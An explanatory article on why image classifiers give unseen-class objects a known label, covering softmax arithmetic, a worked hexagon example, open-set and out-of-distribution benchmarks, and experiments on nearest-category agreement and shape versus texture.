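# How image classifiers label objects from classes they were never trained on

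## Why must a classifier give an unfamiliar object a familiar label?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the list in advance, gather example pictures for each label, and adjust the program's weights (its internal numbers) until the labels it returns mostly match theirs. Much of the research uses ImageNet-1k, a list of 1,000 categories of animals, objects and scenes with about 1.2 million training photographs. A category on the list is called a known class, while an unseen class is one that has no label on the list and no examples in the labelled training data. When the program is given a picture of something from an unseen class, it still returns a label from the list, called the assigned label. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) point out in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* that this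 label is certain to be wrong, because the true category is not on the list.

Warden's *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* describes a phone app for plant diseases that did well on leaves but reported a damaged crop when someone pointed it at a computer keyboard. At an earlier company, Warden had handed out demonstration phones running AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. People who pointed them at their own faces got "oxygen mask" or "seat belt", and someone who pointed one at a plate got "toilet seat". Warden explains that photographs of masks and seat belts mostly had faces in them, while a toilet was the nearest white circular thing on the list of labels. Shared context or shared shape may therefore determine which label an unfamiliar object gets. The classifier always gives some label for a simpler reason, which lies in the last step of its computation.

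### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear rule, very often "replace anything negative with zero" (the ReLU). After many layers, the picture has become a list of feature values. A feature is a pattern in the image, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a wheel, that some unit or direction inside the network responds to.

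The final layer turns features into one raw score for each known class. This score is the logit. In its simplest form the logit of a class is a weighted sum: each feature value times the weight that the class gives to that feature, all added up. A formula called softmax then converts the logits s₁ to s_K of the K known classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K))

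The program returns the class with the largest p_k.

An invented network, far smaller than any real one, is trained on circles, squares and triangles. Its three features are corners, curvature and elongation. Given a hexagon, which has corners but is also roundish, it computes feature values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The circle logit is the weighted sum (−2 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.7) + (0 × 0.1) = 1.6, and the square and triangle logits are calculated the same way.

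| Known class | Weights (corners, curvature, elongation) | Logit | Probability | Logit with features tripled | Probability with features tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | −2, 4, 0 | 1.6 | 58% | 4.8 | 85% |
| Square | 4, −2, 0 | 1.0 | 32% | 3.0 | 14% |
| Triangle | 3, −3, 2 | −0.1 | 11% | −0.3 | 0.5% |

The classifier labels the hexagon a circle, with a probability of about 58%. The formula only compares the circle score with the other two; it doesn't test whether the hexagon is a circle. Subtracting 10 from all three logits would make every score strongly negative but leave the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they don't reflect the overall level of the scores, which might have indicated that none of the classes fits well. With K classes, the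 highest probability can never fall below 1/K, which here is a third. Even in a tie, the software picks one class, usually the first on the list.

The classifier therefore has no output that means "none of these". *Recognition Awareness* (2021) proposes reading each softmax output as the probability of a class given that the input belongs to one of the known classes. "58% circle" then means "58% likely to be a circle, if this is a circle, a square or a triangle". A hexagon is none of these, so the number has no useful meaning. Warden points out a second assumption, that classes appear in use about as often as they did in training. An animal classifier with a penguin label will presumably label some animals in the Amazon as penguins, even though no penguins live there.

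A classifier can instead score each class separately with a sigmoid, a function that turns one logit into a number between zero and one and ignores the other logits. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) argues for this approach, on the ground that softmax gives an unknown object high confidence merely by finding the most similar known class. In the invented network, separate scoring would help in the case with 10 subtracted, where all three outputs would fall almost to zero. It would not help with the original hexagon, whose sigmoid score for "circle" is 0.83. Developers can also attach a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs or add an "unknown" label, but the network would have to learn that label from examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything outside the known classes.

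### Why the confidence can be high

A classifier that must choose a label can still give that label a low probability. A simple cut-off could therefore reject an unknown object if every class received a low probability. Bendale and Boult (2015) tested such a cut-off in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* and found that it helped somewhat but was still weak. One of their pictures, of rocks, was labelled "baseball".

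The last two columns of the table show one way confidence can grow without new evidence. If all three of the hexagon's feature values triple, as they might in such a network when the drawing is bolder and higher-contrast, the balance between corners and curvature stays the same. The object is no more circular, but the gap between the circle and square logits grows from 0.6 to 1.8. Since softmax is exponential in that gap, the probability of "circle" rises from 58% to about 85%.

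Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network assign one class a probability arbitrarily close to 1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the multiplier grows, the input eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to the multiplier, which pushes the probability of one class toward 1. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in such a region.

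The result from Hein and colleagues scales the input, whereas the hexagon example scales the features. They note that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. They also prove that a radial basis function network, a different type of classifier whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data. High confidence therefore depends on the architecture and the training, but even this network has to pick a class because its list of classes is fixed.

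Newer models such as CLIP still choose from a list of classes, but the user supplies the list as text. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and it can classify without further training by measuring how well a picture matches each class name and applying softmax to the match scores. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models, despite their broad training, often misclassify objects missing from the list. Adding more and more names did not solve the problem and worsened performance on the original task. A model that writes a free description doesn't have to choose from a list unless the user asks it to.

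### A new kind of thing, or a familiar thing that looks different

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is drawn from a different source than the training data. The term covers two situations, which *COOkeD* (2025) calls by their usual technical names. Semantic shift means that the object's class is unseen, while covariate shift means that the class is known and only the appearance has changed, such as through new lighting, another camera, or a painting instead of a photograph. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) remarks that a blurry dog is still a dog. A classifier with a "dog" label should therefore return that label.

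Classifiers also make many errors on unfamiliar examples of classes they were trained on. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a cat-versus-dog classifier on some breeds and tested it on others, and trained a gender classifier on faces aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people. Among predictions made with 99% confidence, the gender classifier was 12 times as likely to be wrong on the unfamiliar ages as on the familiar ones. Unlike the hexagon, the images in these tests had a correct label that the classifier could have chosen.

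Whether an object belongs to an unseen class or is a known class with a changed appearance depends on the classifier's list of labels. A breed missing from the training pictures is a changed appearance for a classifier whose labels are "cat" and "dog", but an unseen class for one whose labels are breeds. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that one must say what the classifier is for before calling anything anomalous. Both can also occur at once, as when a network trained on colour photographs is shown a hexagon in black outline. The shape and the style of picture are both new, and either may affect the label.

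### Near and far

Unseen classes also differ in how far they lie from the known ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives examples for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes such as mammals, flowers and vehicles. Photographs of house numbers are far from those classes, while pictures from CIFAR-10, a similar set with classes such as cat, horse and truck, are near. The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is guessing. At the time, the best methods reached about 0.99 on the house numbers and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. The near task is not easy for people either. The researchers tried a version of it themselves and scored about 0.96.

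Researchers do not agree on what makes an unfamiliar class near to the training classes. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a near test set differs from the training data only in its classes, while a far one also looks obviously different. The later version by Zhang and colleagues sorts test sets by content for CIFAR. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes are too varied for this approach, it sorts them by how badly detectors performed. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) measures nearness by how readily a group of classifiers confuses pictures from unfamiliar classes with known classes.

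Explaining assigned labels requires a measure of resemblance that does not come from the classifier's errors. If objects are called "near" because the classifier often confuses them, then saying that it confuses near objects is true by definition and explains nothing.

### Two ways to run the experiment

Researchers can test how a classifier labels unfamiliar objects in two ways. In a held-out-class experiment, they remove a class, such as zebras, from the training set, train a network on the rest, and then show it the removed images. They can also take a network that is already trained and show it pictures of objects outside its set of labels.

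Ahmed and Courville argue for taking the unseen class from the same dataset as the known ones. Every dataset has quirks from how it was collected, and a network or a detector may pick up on those instead of the object. Within one dataset, the quirks are largely the same for the known and unseen classes. Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out each class in turn, since the result of a single split may be due to luck. They also propose harder tests with closely related classes, such as six kinds of spider, holding out one kind at a time.

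Each class removed requires retraining the network, which usually keeps the experiments small. Zhang and colleagues mention the common practice of splitting CIFAR-10 into six known and four unseen classes, and object that so few categories poorly represent the real world. Removing a class also changes the network, so the result describes a similar network rather than the original. And the removed object can still appear in pictures with other labels. AlexNet had no "face" label, but faces were common in its seat-belt pictures.

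Testing a finished network on outside categories avoids the retraining and evaluates the model that people actually use. But the tester no longer controls the pictures, which may differ from the training set in source and style, and some of them contain objects from known classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the popular outside test sets for ImageNet-1k. Leaving unclear cases aside, they found an object from a known class in 59.5% of the images in one set of scenes (Places) and 57% in one of living species. A set of plants had the lowest share, 2.5%. Sometimes a whole category overlapped, as with "hayfield" in the test set and "hay" on ImageNet's list. In other images the known object was only in the background, as when a good network recognised the oranges behind a flying fox. Even Warden's plate is a doubtful example, because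 Bitterwolf and colleagues count "plate" among ImageNet's labels.

They responded with a set of 5,879 images that they had checked one by one. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, also avoided the problem of source by searching ImageNet's own validation pictures for mislabelled objects that belong to no class on the list, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". They found 655 images of 522 unseen classes, all from the same collection process as the known ones. The set is not a neutral sample, because every picture in it had already misled a human annotator, so its objects resemble the known classes unusually closely.

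### When "unseen" is hard to guarantee

Both designs assume that the researcher knows what was in the network's training data. That is roughly true for a network trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, but most strong classifiers are now pretrained on a much larger collection, and for them the assumption often fails. Several outside test sets, including ImageNet-O, take their pictures from ImageNet-21k, which contains ImageNet-1k. Three of the eight supervised networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels. Such a network may have learnt a label for the "unseen" object and then lost it when its developers fitted it to ImageNet-1k's shorter list. The uncertainty is greater still with CLIP. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that the everyday objects in current tests inevitably overlap with such models'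 pretraining data.

It is less clear how much this distorts results. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) describes a direct test in which the researchers removed related classes from ImageNet and retrained the feature-extracting network. For the unseen class "desk chair" in a dataset of office objects, for example, they removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. Results changed only marginally. This is reassuring, but the test covered one dataset and one older type of network, on the task of discovering new categories. It doesn't show how assigned labels would be affected in a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

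Known classes can also be included by mistake in a set of supposedly unseen classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test for this that needs no retraining. If a simple classifier given the labels can separate the suspect class almost perfectly, but a detector trained only on known classes rates it as familiar, the class was probably in the training data. In controlled trials, the test identified 18 of 20 such leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 cases without a leak.

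For CLIP-like models, the 2025 survey suggests moving to specialised material, such as pathology slides or satellite images, which web collections are less likely to cover. That would make it more believable that the model had not seen the classes in training. But a tissue slide looks like almost nothing on an ordinary list of objects, so its label would do little to explain why a classifier labels a hexagon a circle.

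## Which known labels do photographs of unseen classes receive?

An object detector draws a box around each thing in a picture and gives the box a label from a fixed list. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows detectors with no "goat" or "bed" label labelling a goat as a cow and a bed as a sofa. They labelled a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse. These wrong labels are sensible, but the paper uses the pictures to promote a method that avoids such mistakes, so the pictures can't show how often an unseen object gets a sensible label. Measuring that requires a count over many images and an independent measure of resemblance.

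### Agreement with the nearest training image

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, used about the simplest measure there is. In held-out-class experiments, they looked up the closest training image for every image of the removed class. Nearest-category accuracy is the share of these images for which the network's label matches the label of that closest training image:

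nearest-category accuracy = (number of unseen-class images x with f(x) = y(x)) / (number of unseen-class images)

Here f(x) is the label the network assigns to x, and y(x) is the label of the training image closest to x, which is the label a simple nearest-neighbour classifier would assign. "Accuracy" is slightly misleading, since neither label is correct. The number measures how often the two labels agree.

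Closeness is the straight-line distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixels. This measure doesn't account for what a picture shows. Two photographs may be close because both have pale sky at the top, while a photograph of a cat may be far from a copy in which the cat has moved a little to the left.

Yang and colleagues ran the experiment on four datasets, removing one class at a time. They removed each of the ten classes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They removed airplanes, deer or trucks from CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, they used the dataset's 20 broad groups as labels and removed aquatic mammals, fruit and vegetables, or large man-made outdoor things. They also removed one of three classes from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives averages over the removed classes. Chance is one divided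 by the number of labels left.

| Dataset | Labels left | Chance | Pixels, ordinary training | Pixels, best robust training | Learned features, ordinary training | Learned features, best robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 11% | 49% | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 11% | 24% | 37% | 82% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 groups | 19 | 5% | 18% | 29% | 66% | 73% |
| ImageNet subset | 99 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 12% | 16% |

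With ordinary training, the network's label matches that of the nearest image, measured by pixels, two to four times as often as chance would predict. Yang and colleagues found this excess statistically significant for every network, so the assigned labels are not random. But on the colour photographs the two labels still differ at least three times out of four, so pixel resemblance explains only a small part of the pattern.

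Beating uniform chance is also a fairly weak test, because high agreement on a digit may just mean that the digit as a whole resembles one other digit. Suppose a network labels 80% of unseen 4s as 9, and 80% of those 4s have a 9 as their closest training image. The network's label would then match the closest image's label on at least 64% of the 4s, even if it had nothing to do with which particular 4 the network was shown. A stricter test would compare the real agreement with the agreement that remains after shuffling the images within the unseen class.

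The results for single digits fit this reading. An ordinary network's label matched that of the nearest image 76% of the time with 4s removed, but only 27% of the time with 1s removed. Yang and colleagues mention that 4s and 9s look alike, but say they have no clear conjecture about why some classes score so much higher than others.

A class can have low nearest-category accuracy even if nearly all its images receive the same label. The CIFAR-10 network trained without trucks agreed with the nearest image on about 15% of trucks, barely above chance. It could still have labelled nearly every truck "automobile" while the closest image in pixels was a ship or a horse against a similar background. Nearest-category accuracy compares two labels for each image and doesn't directly measure how many different labels the class receives.

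There is some evidence at the level of single images. Yang and colleagues sorted the unseen colour photographs by distance to the training set, and the network's label generally matched the nearest training image's label more often for the closer photographs. They found no clear link for the digits. They also tested networks on images of known classes with added noise, blur, snow and similar damage, and agreement with the nearest image was above chance in all 255 combinations of dataset, damage and severity. These images have a correct label, and networks were more likely to give it when they agreed with the nearest neighbour. Under the heaviest random noise, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on 66% of the images where it agreed and on 27% of the others.

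### Distance in learned features

Networks probably label an unseen object to some degree by its closest match in learned features rather than in pixels. The experiment's much higher figures for features are evidence of this, but weaker evidence than they seem.

For these columns, Yang and colleagues first trained a separate network on the known classes and replaced every image with that network's last-layer values. They then trained new classifiers on those values and measured distances between them. The 24% and 82% for CIFAR-10 therefore come from different classifiers.

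The features also come from a network that had learned to separate the known labels. If that network gives an airplane features similar to those of ships, the airplane's nearest neighbour will be a ship. The 82% then comes close to measuring how often two classifiers trained on the same labels agree. This is circular, though less so than defining "near" as "often confused".

On the ImageNet subset, the classifiers trained on those features recognised only about 22% of test images from the known classes, so the low agreement on unseen classes, 12%, is weak evidence about a network with good features. On MNIST, switching from pixels to features made almost no difference, perhaps because pixel distance already captures much of what matters in small, centred images of digits.

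### The effect of adversarially robust training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, in a direction chosen to change the network's label. Robust training guards against this by keeping the prediction steady inside a ball of radius r around each training image. One of the two methods that Yang and colleagues used, TRADES, minimises

error on the training image + β × (largest change in the predicted probabilities within distance r)

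where β sets the weight of the second term. With pixel distance, robust networks agreed with the nearest training image more often than ordinary ones in all nine experiments on colour photographs, for every robust method and radius tried. The digits were less uniform, with a gain for seven to ten of the ten digits depending on the method.

Few unseen images fall inside the protected balls around training images, so most of their labels can't be explained as inherited from the image at the centre. Yang and colleagues took the training image closest to each unseen image and used several attack programs to search for the adversarial example nearest to that training image. The distance between the two shows how far the protection reaches. In 186 of 190 networks, fewer than 2% of the unseen images lay within that distance of their closest training image. Robust training therefore changes labels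 far outside the region it directly constrains. A training image's label can extend a long way towards other natural images, yet change after a much smaller step in an adversarial direction.

Why this happens is unclear. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the inductive bias of robust networks (their built-in tendency to extend a pattern one way rather than another), but that describes the effect more than it explains it. They also tried adapting the protected region to the data. In the most direct version, the region approximated the whole area closer to a given training image than to any image with a different label. Compared with TRADES, agreement rose from 36% to 42% for deer but fell from 53% to 38% for the digit 1.

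The robust networks were also less accurate. In one comparison with airplanes removed, accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes was 90% after ordinary training and 66% after TRADES. Some of the extra agreement may arise because the robust networks classify more crudely, relying more on overall colour and layout, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Yang and colleagues also prove that labelling unseen points by their nearest category can require far fewer training examples than recognising them as unseen. In the simplest case, the data are points on a line. Positive examples nearly always lie between 1 and 2, but with a small probability ε they lie between 3 and 4. Negative examples mirror this on the other side of zero, and the unseen points lie above 5 or below −5. About thirty examples almost guarantee a boundary near zero, which gives every unseen point the label of its nearest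 category. But to learn that 3.5 belongs to a known category and 5.5 does not, a program needs training examples from the rare region, and getting one takes on the order of 1/ε examples. A network may therefore give unseen objects the label of their nearest category without being able to tell that they are unseen.

### Rangoli and microscope pictures

A more recent test, on networks with the full list of ImageNet labels, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2 on 100 pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, and 100 of microscopy. People recognise both subjects easily, but neither has an ImageNet label.

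The rangoli and microscopy pictures received a wide range of labels. ResNet-50's most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures and 15% of the microscopy pictures, while MobileNetV2's covered 14% and 12%. The five most common labels covered between 37% and 63% of the pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for pictures of cats, dogs and cars. Ponde and colleagues describe the labels as unrelated to one another. Activity patterns inside the networks also varied more from picture to picture for the two unseen subjects than for the familiar ones.

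The comparison with cats, dogs and cars exaggerates the difference, because Ponde and colleagues first merged the labels for individual breeds and car types into broad groups. ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds, so the labels for dog pictures would have looked much more scattered without the merging. The pictures also came from outside collections, so some of the scatter may come from unfamiliar image styles as well as unfamiliar subjects.

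The labels are "scattered" but not random. Five labels covered at least 37% of the pictures here, whereas labels handed out evenly from a list of 1,000 would put only 0.5% under any five. With only nine labels left, as in CIFAR-10, even random labelling would put 56% under five labels. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they appear to, because Yang and colleagues counted agreement with a neighbour on short lists, while Ponde and colleagues counted the spread of labels on a long one. "Unrelated" also describes the labels' meanings, and things with unrelated labels can still look alike.

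### When labels concentrate and when they scatter

How consistently an unseen class gets the same label depends on how much the gap between logits varies from image to image. In the invented network, the hexagon's circle logit was 0.6 above its square logit. Other hexagons would differ a little in size, angle and line, so their gaps would vary around 0.6. If the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and we ignore the triangle logit, about 98% of hexagons are labeled "circle". With a standard deviation of 1.2, only about 69% are.

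Labels therefore concentrate when the gap between the best and second-best class scores is large compared with the variation among the unseen images. They scatter when the images vary a lot or when several known classes have nearly equal scores. Near-ties are more likely when the list of known classes is long and contains many similar ones. Labels can concentrate even when confidence is low, since a classifier could label nearly every hexagon "circle" with a probability of only about 58%.

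Some evidence on close relatives comes from zero-shot recognition, in which a program must identify classes from descriptions instead of training pictures. In *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019) tried a deliberately trivial method. They paired each unseen class with its closest known class and treated the known label as the unseen one. For example, if the known classes are horses and TV monitors and the unseen ones are zebras and laptops, the label "horse" is read as zebra and "TV monitor" as laptop.

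They measured how well a set of classes suits this trick with a ratio:

r = (distance from an unseen class to its closest known class) / (distance from it to the closest other unseen class)

Distances are steps in WordNet, a large dictionary that arranges words into a hierarchy of kinds. In the example, a zebra is two steps from a horse and four from a laptop, so the ratio r is 0.5. On a standard test of 1,589 classes close to ImageNet's known ones, where the average ratio was 0.55, the trivial method identified 20.27% of images, compared with about 0.06% for random guessing. On 500 classes that Hascoet and colleagues selected for high ratios, it identified 1.2%, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing.

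When each unseen class has a close relative among the known classes, its images tend to receive that relative's label. The drop to 1.2% is harder to interpret. The labels may have scattered, but the method also fails if all images of two unseen classes receive the same label, because that label can't represent both. A high ratio of unseen to known classes makes this likely. Many classes in the easier test were also subtypes or parents of a known class, so some of their images arguably had a correct label available.

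Even on the harder set, the known classes carry information about unseen objects. An older method, ConSE, averages the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning, learned from text) of the known labels to which a classifier gives the highest probabilities. It then picks the unseen class whose name has the vector closest to this average. ConSE correctly identified 10.65% of the images, about fifty times the rate expected from guessing. An object with no close relative among the known classes may still produce a recognisable mixture of labels, but keeping only the top label discards most of that mixture.

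Unfamiliar images that receive the same label also tend to resemble one another. In *DCAC*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the unfamiliar images under each ImageNet label into high-confidence and low-confidence groups. With both ResNet-50 and CLIP, the low-confidence images were on average more similar to the high-confidence unfamiliar ones than to familiar images with the same label. This suggests that the unfamiliar images under a label can form a fairly uniform group that isn't typical of the class itself. However, the similarity was measured using the networks' own features, and images from the same outside dataset may resemble each other simply because they share a source.

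### Similar looks or similar kinds

When a classifier labels an unseen dog breed as another breed, the reason could be that both are dogs or that they look alike. These explanations are hard to separate for most animals, because related animals usually look alike. WordNet at least provides a measure of relatedness that does not depend on the classifier.

In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used a class hierarchy in an early large test with about 16,000 unseen ImageNet classes. They let the network answer with a broader category, so that it should label an unfamiliar kind of cat "new cat". One method starts at the top of the hierarchy and moves down until the network is no longer confident about which branch to take. Another creates practice cases by temporarily deleting known classes. If "Persian cat" is deleted, the right answer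 for a picture of a Persian is "new cat", and if all cats are deleted, it is "new animal".

The two methods combined found the exact closest category for 18.78% of unseen images, with the network set so that it still labelled half of the known-class images exactly right. An adapted older method reached 10.89%. There were nearly 1,400 possible answers, and Lee and colleagues write that most of the wrong ones were not far from the right place in the hierarchy. In one example, the older method labelled an American foxhound as a beagle. Accuracy was higher on smaller sets with simpler hierarchies, reaching 53.57% for ten unseen animal classes and 43.29% for fifty unseen bird classes.

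Hascoet and colleagues also found that images often received the names of related classes. When a simple zero-shot program could choose from both known and unseen names, it picked the exact class for only 1.9% of images. For another 39%, it picked a parent or child of the right class, as when it labelled cathartids (the New World vultures) simply as vultures. The study counted sibling classes as unrelated errors, so the true share of related labels may have been higher. However, the program had learned from word vectors as well as pictures, which could have strengthened the effect of meaning on its choices.

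There is less evidence for tools and other objects. One count comes from the mislabelled ImageNet pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, although it covers the dataset's labels, not a network's output. Of the 655 images, 358 (54.7%) showed a close sibling of the labelled class, such as a concert tuba labelled "French horn" or a tayra, a member of the weasel family, labelled "weasel". The other 297 matched their labels more loosely, sometimes only in appearance, as with a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb" and a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool". The proportions may be quite different for a network. Comparable counts of the labels networks assign to cleaned sets of unseen classes are hard to find, because papers that use such sets mostly report how many images a detector flags.

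A network can confuse known classes whose photographs look alike, even if the classes are unrelated in meaning. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) estimates from a network's weights which classes it treats as similar, and compares the result with WordNet. Most of the similar pairs are related in meaning, but one pairs robins with stages. The paper suggests that both often appear against the sky, and that some instruments on a stage look like the branches in many photographs of robins. The rock beauty, a reef fish, is paired with coral reefs, where it lives. The fish and the reef are different kinds of thing, but they appear in the same photographs, much like the faces and seat belts in AlexNet's training pictures.

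Background may have the same effect on unseen classes. Wu and colleagues note that landscape photographs from an outside set of scenes tend to receive scenery labels, and cite earlier work in which networks relied on backgrounds shared by many pictures of a class. An unseen tool could get the label of another tool because both usually lie on a workbench. Separating the two causes would require pictures of the same tool on different backgrounds.

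CLIP's labels are text, and Wu and colleagues found that some unfamiliar images closely matched the name of a known class even though they clearly did not look like that class. In such cases, neither the nearest training picture nor the nearest branch of WordNet necessarily predicts the label.

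## What happens when an unfamiliar shape is drawn or pasted into an image?

In a drawing, an experimenter can change a shape's outline and leave everything else alone, which makes it easier to find out what the assigned label depends on. In a photograph, swapping one tool for another changes the outline, colour, texture and shadows together. Held-out digits offer less control than drawings because nobody set the slant and thickness of the handwriting.

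### A controlled experiment

Suppose again that circles, squares and triangles are the known classes and the hexagon is unseen. A program draws thousands of training pictures and picks each shape's size, position, colour and surface texture at random, independently of its class. If most squares were red, the network could learn to label red things "square", and might then give a red hexagon that label because of its colour rather than its outline. After training, the program draws hexagons, varying these properties over the same ranges, so only the outline is new. The experimenter records the logits and probabilities of all three classes for every drawing, because the top label alone doesn't distinguish a hexagon labelled "circle" at 51% from one labelled "circle" at 99%.

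Each hexagon also needs two comparison pictures. One is blank, with the same background but no shape, and shows which label the network gives by default. Real networks usually add a constant to each logit, which can raise one class's score above the others. If the invented network added 0.8 to every square logit, the hexagon would score 1.6 for circle and 1.8 for square, and its label would change to "square". But the network would also label a blank picture, with all features at zero, "square" with a probability of 53%. Subtracting the blank picture's logits from the hexagon's leaves 1.6 for circle and 1.0 for square, so the hexagon itself still counts more towards "circle". In a deep network this subtraction is only a rough guide, because the combined effect of shape and background isn't just the sum of their separate effects.

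The other comparison picture replaces the hexagon with a known shape of the same size, colour and texture. If the network also labels a tiny square in the corner "circle", that label probably depends more on the hexagon's size or position than on its outline.

### Colour, line, area and pasted edges

Changing only the colours of a silhouette can greatly change how a network labels it. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested VGG-19, an older ImageNet network, on silhouettes of 40 objects from classes it was trained on. When the silhouettes were black on white, the network's top five labels included the right one for 20 objects. When they were red, this fell to 9, and the top five labels for a cannon included "fire engine". When they were white on black, it fell to 7.

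Drawing only the outline of the same silhouettes cut the number to 3. In another set of 40 outline drawings, "envelope" was the first or second choice for 14. Baker and colleagues suggest that thin black lines on white look like photographs of envelopes. An ImageNet network might therefore label an outlined hexagon "envelope" because of the drawing style. Checking this would require testing a circle drawn in the same style.

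Networks trained only on drawings have similar trouble. In *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*, Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016) trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical rectangles. After training on about 100 filled rectangles per class, it sorted filled ellipses almost perfectly. Changing the line style did more harm than changing the shape. After training on outlined rectangles, the network did much worse on filled ones, and more training images didn't make the results steadier.

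Area is harder to control, because shapes of equal width differ in area. A hexagon measuring 100 pixels from corner to corner covers about 6,500 pixels, while a circle 100 pixels wide covers about 7,900 and a square 10,000. An experimenter can match widths or areas but not both. One solution is to vary size so much in training that area hardly predicts the class, then compare the hexagons with known shapes at equal width and again at equal area.

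A shape pasted into a photograph may also have a sharper edge than anything else in the scene or lighting that doesn't match, and it hides whatever is underneath. Pasting in a familiar shape with the same edge and colour would help separate these effects from the effect of the new outline. So would pasting in a hexagonal patch copied from elsewhere in the background, which adds a seam but no new colour or texture.

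The label may also fail to show the shape's effect if the image contains a known object. Suppose pasting a hexagon beside a dog lowers the dog logit from 9 to 7 and raises the honeycomb logit from 1 to 5. The label is still "dog", so the hexagon's effect is visible only in the logits.

### Circles, squares and shapes made from their parts

Published experiments that follow all these steps are hard to find. The closest is probably *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2020). They replaced the 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with two, "circle" and "square". They then retrained the network on white outlines of many sizes and positions until it misclassified only 1% to 2% of new circles and squares.

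The test shapes were squares with edges made of half-circles, and circles with edges made of right-angled corners. AlexNet labelled all four of the curvy squares "circle". It labelled two of the four jagged circles "square" and the other two, which had the smallest corners, "circle". The probability of the chosen label was above 96% every time. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network relied on short stretches of contour, such as a curve or a corner, rather than the overall form.

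If that is right, AlexNet should label a large hexagon "square", since a hexagon has straight lines and corners. But such predictions are risky, as another network in the same study shows. This network, a ResNet-50, had earlier been trained to rely less on texture. After retraining on circles and squares, it favoured "circle" for every test shape except true squares, a rectangle and a right triangle. It even favoured "circle" for a shape with no curves, a rectangle with corners sticking out from the middle of its sides. Perhaps "circle" was this network's default label, which testing it on a blank picture could have shown.

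AlexNet made few errors on ordinary shapes, all on shapes less than 6 pixels across, mostly squares. A "circle" label for a tiny hexagon would therefore be weak evidence of how the network treats unfamiliar shapes.

The training pictures also affect which features the network uses. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained AlexNet on circles and squares made of straight lines, squiggles, cloud shapes or stars, so that the small parts no longer predicted the label. Its labels then matched the overall form for six of the eight test shapes, up from two. Further tests indicated that the network still wasn't sensitive to how the parts were arranged, so it had probably found some other feature that happened to work. Eight test pictures are a small sample, and the study did not vary colour. But it shows that a network can learn two shapes almost perfectly and still label new ones in a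 way no person would.

A later experiment included hexagons, although the task was different. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) showed networks two polygons, one with a red dot inside, and trained them to report whether the dotted one had more sides. The networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but fell to chance on those with six to ten. This task had a correct answer, whereas a classifier trained only on circles, squares and triangles has no correct label for a hexagon. Still, the result gives little reason to expect such a classifier to label a hexagon a square because six is closer to four than to three.

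### Outline, texture and arrangement

Whether ImageNet networks rely more on outline or on texture has been in dispute for years. The best-known test comes from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who in 2019 used a program to repaint one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. They computed

shape bias = (labels that match the shape) / (labels that match the shape or the texture)

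and found that people mostly chose the shape and convolutional networks (networks that scan an image with small filters) mostly chose the texture.

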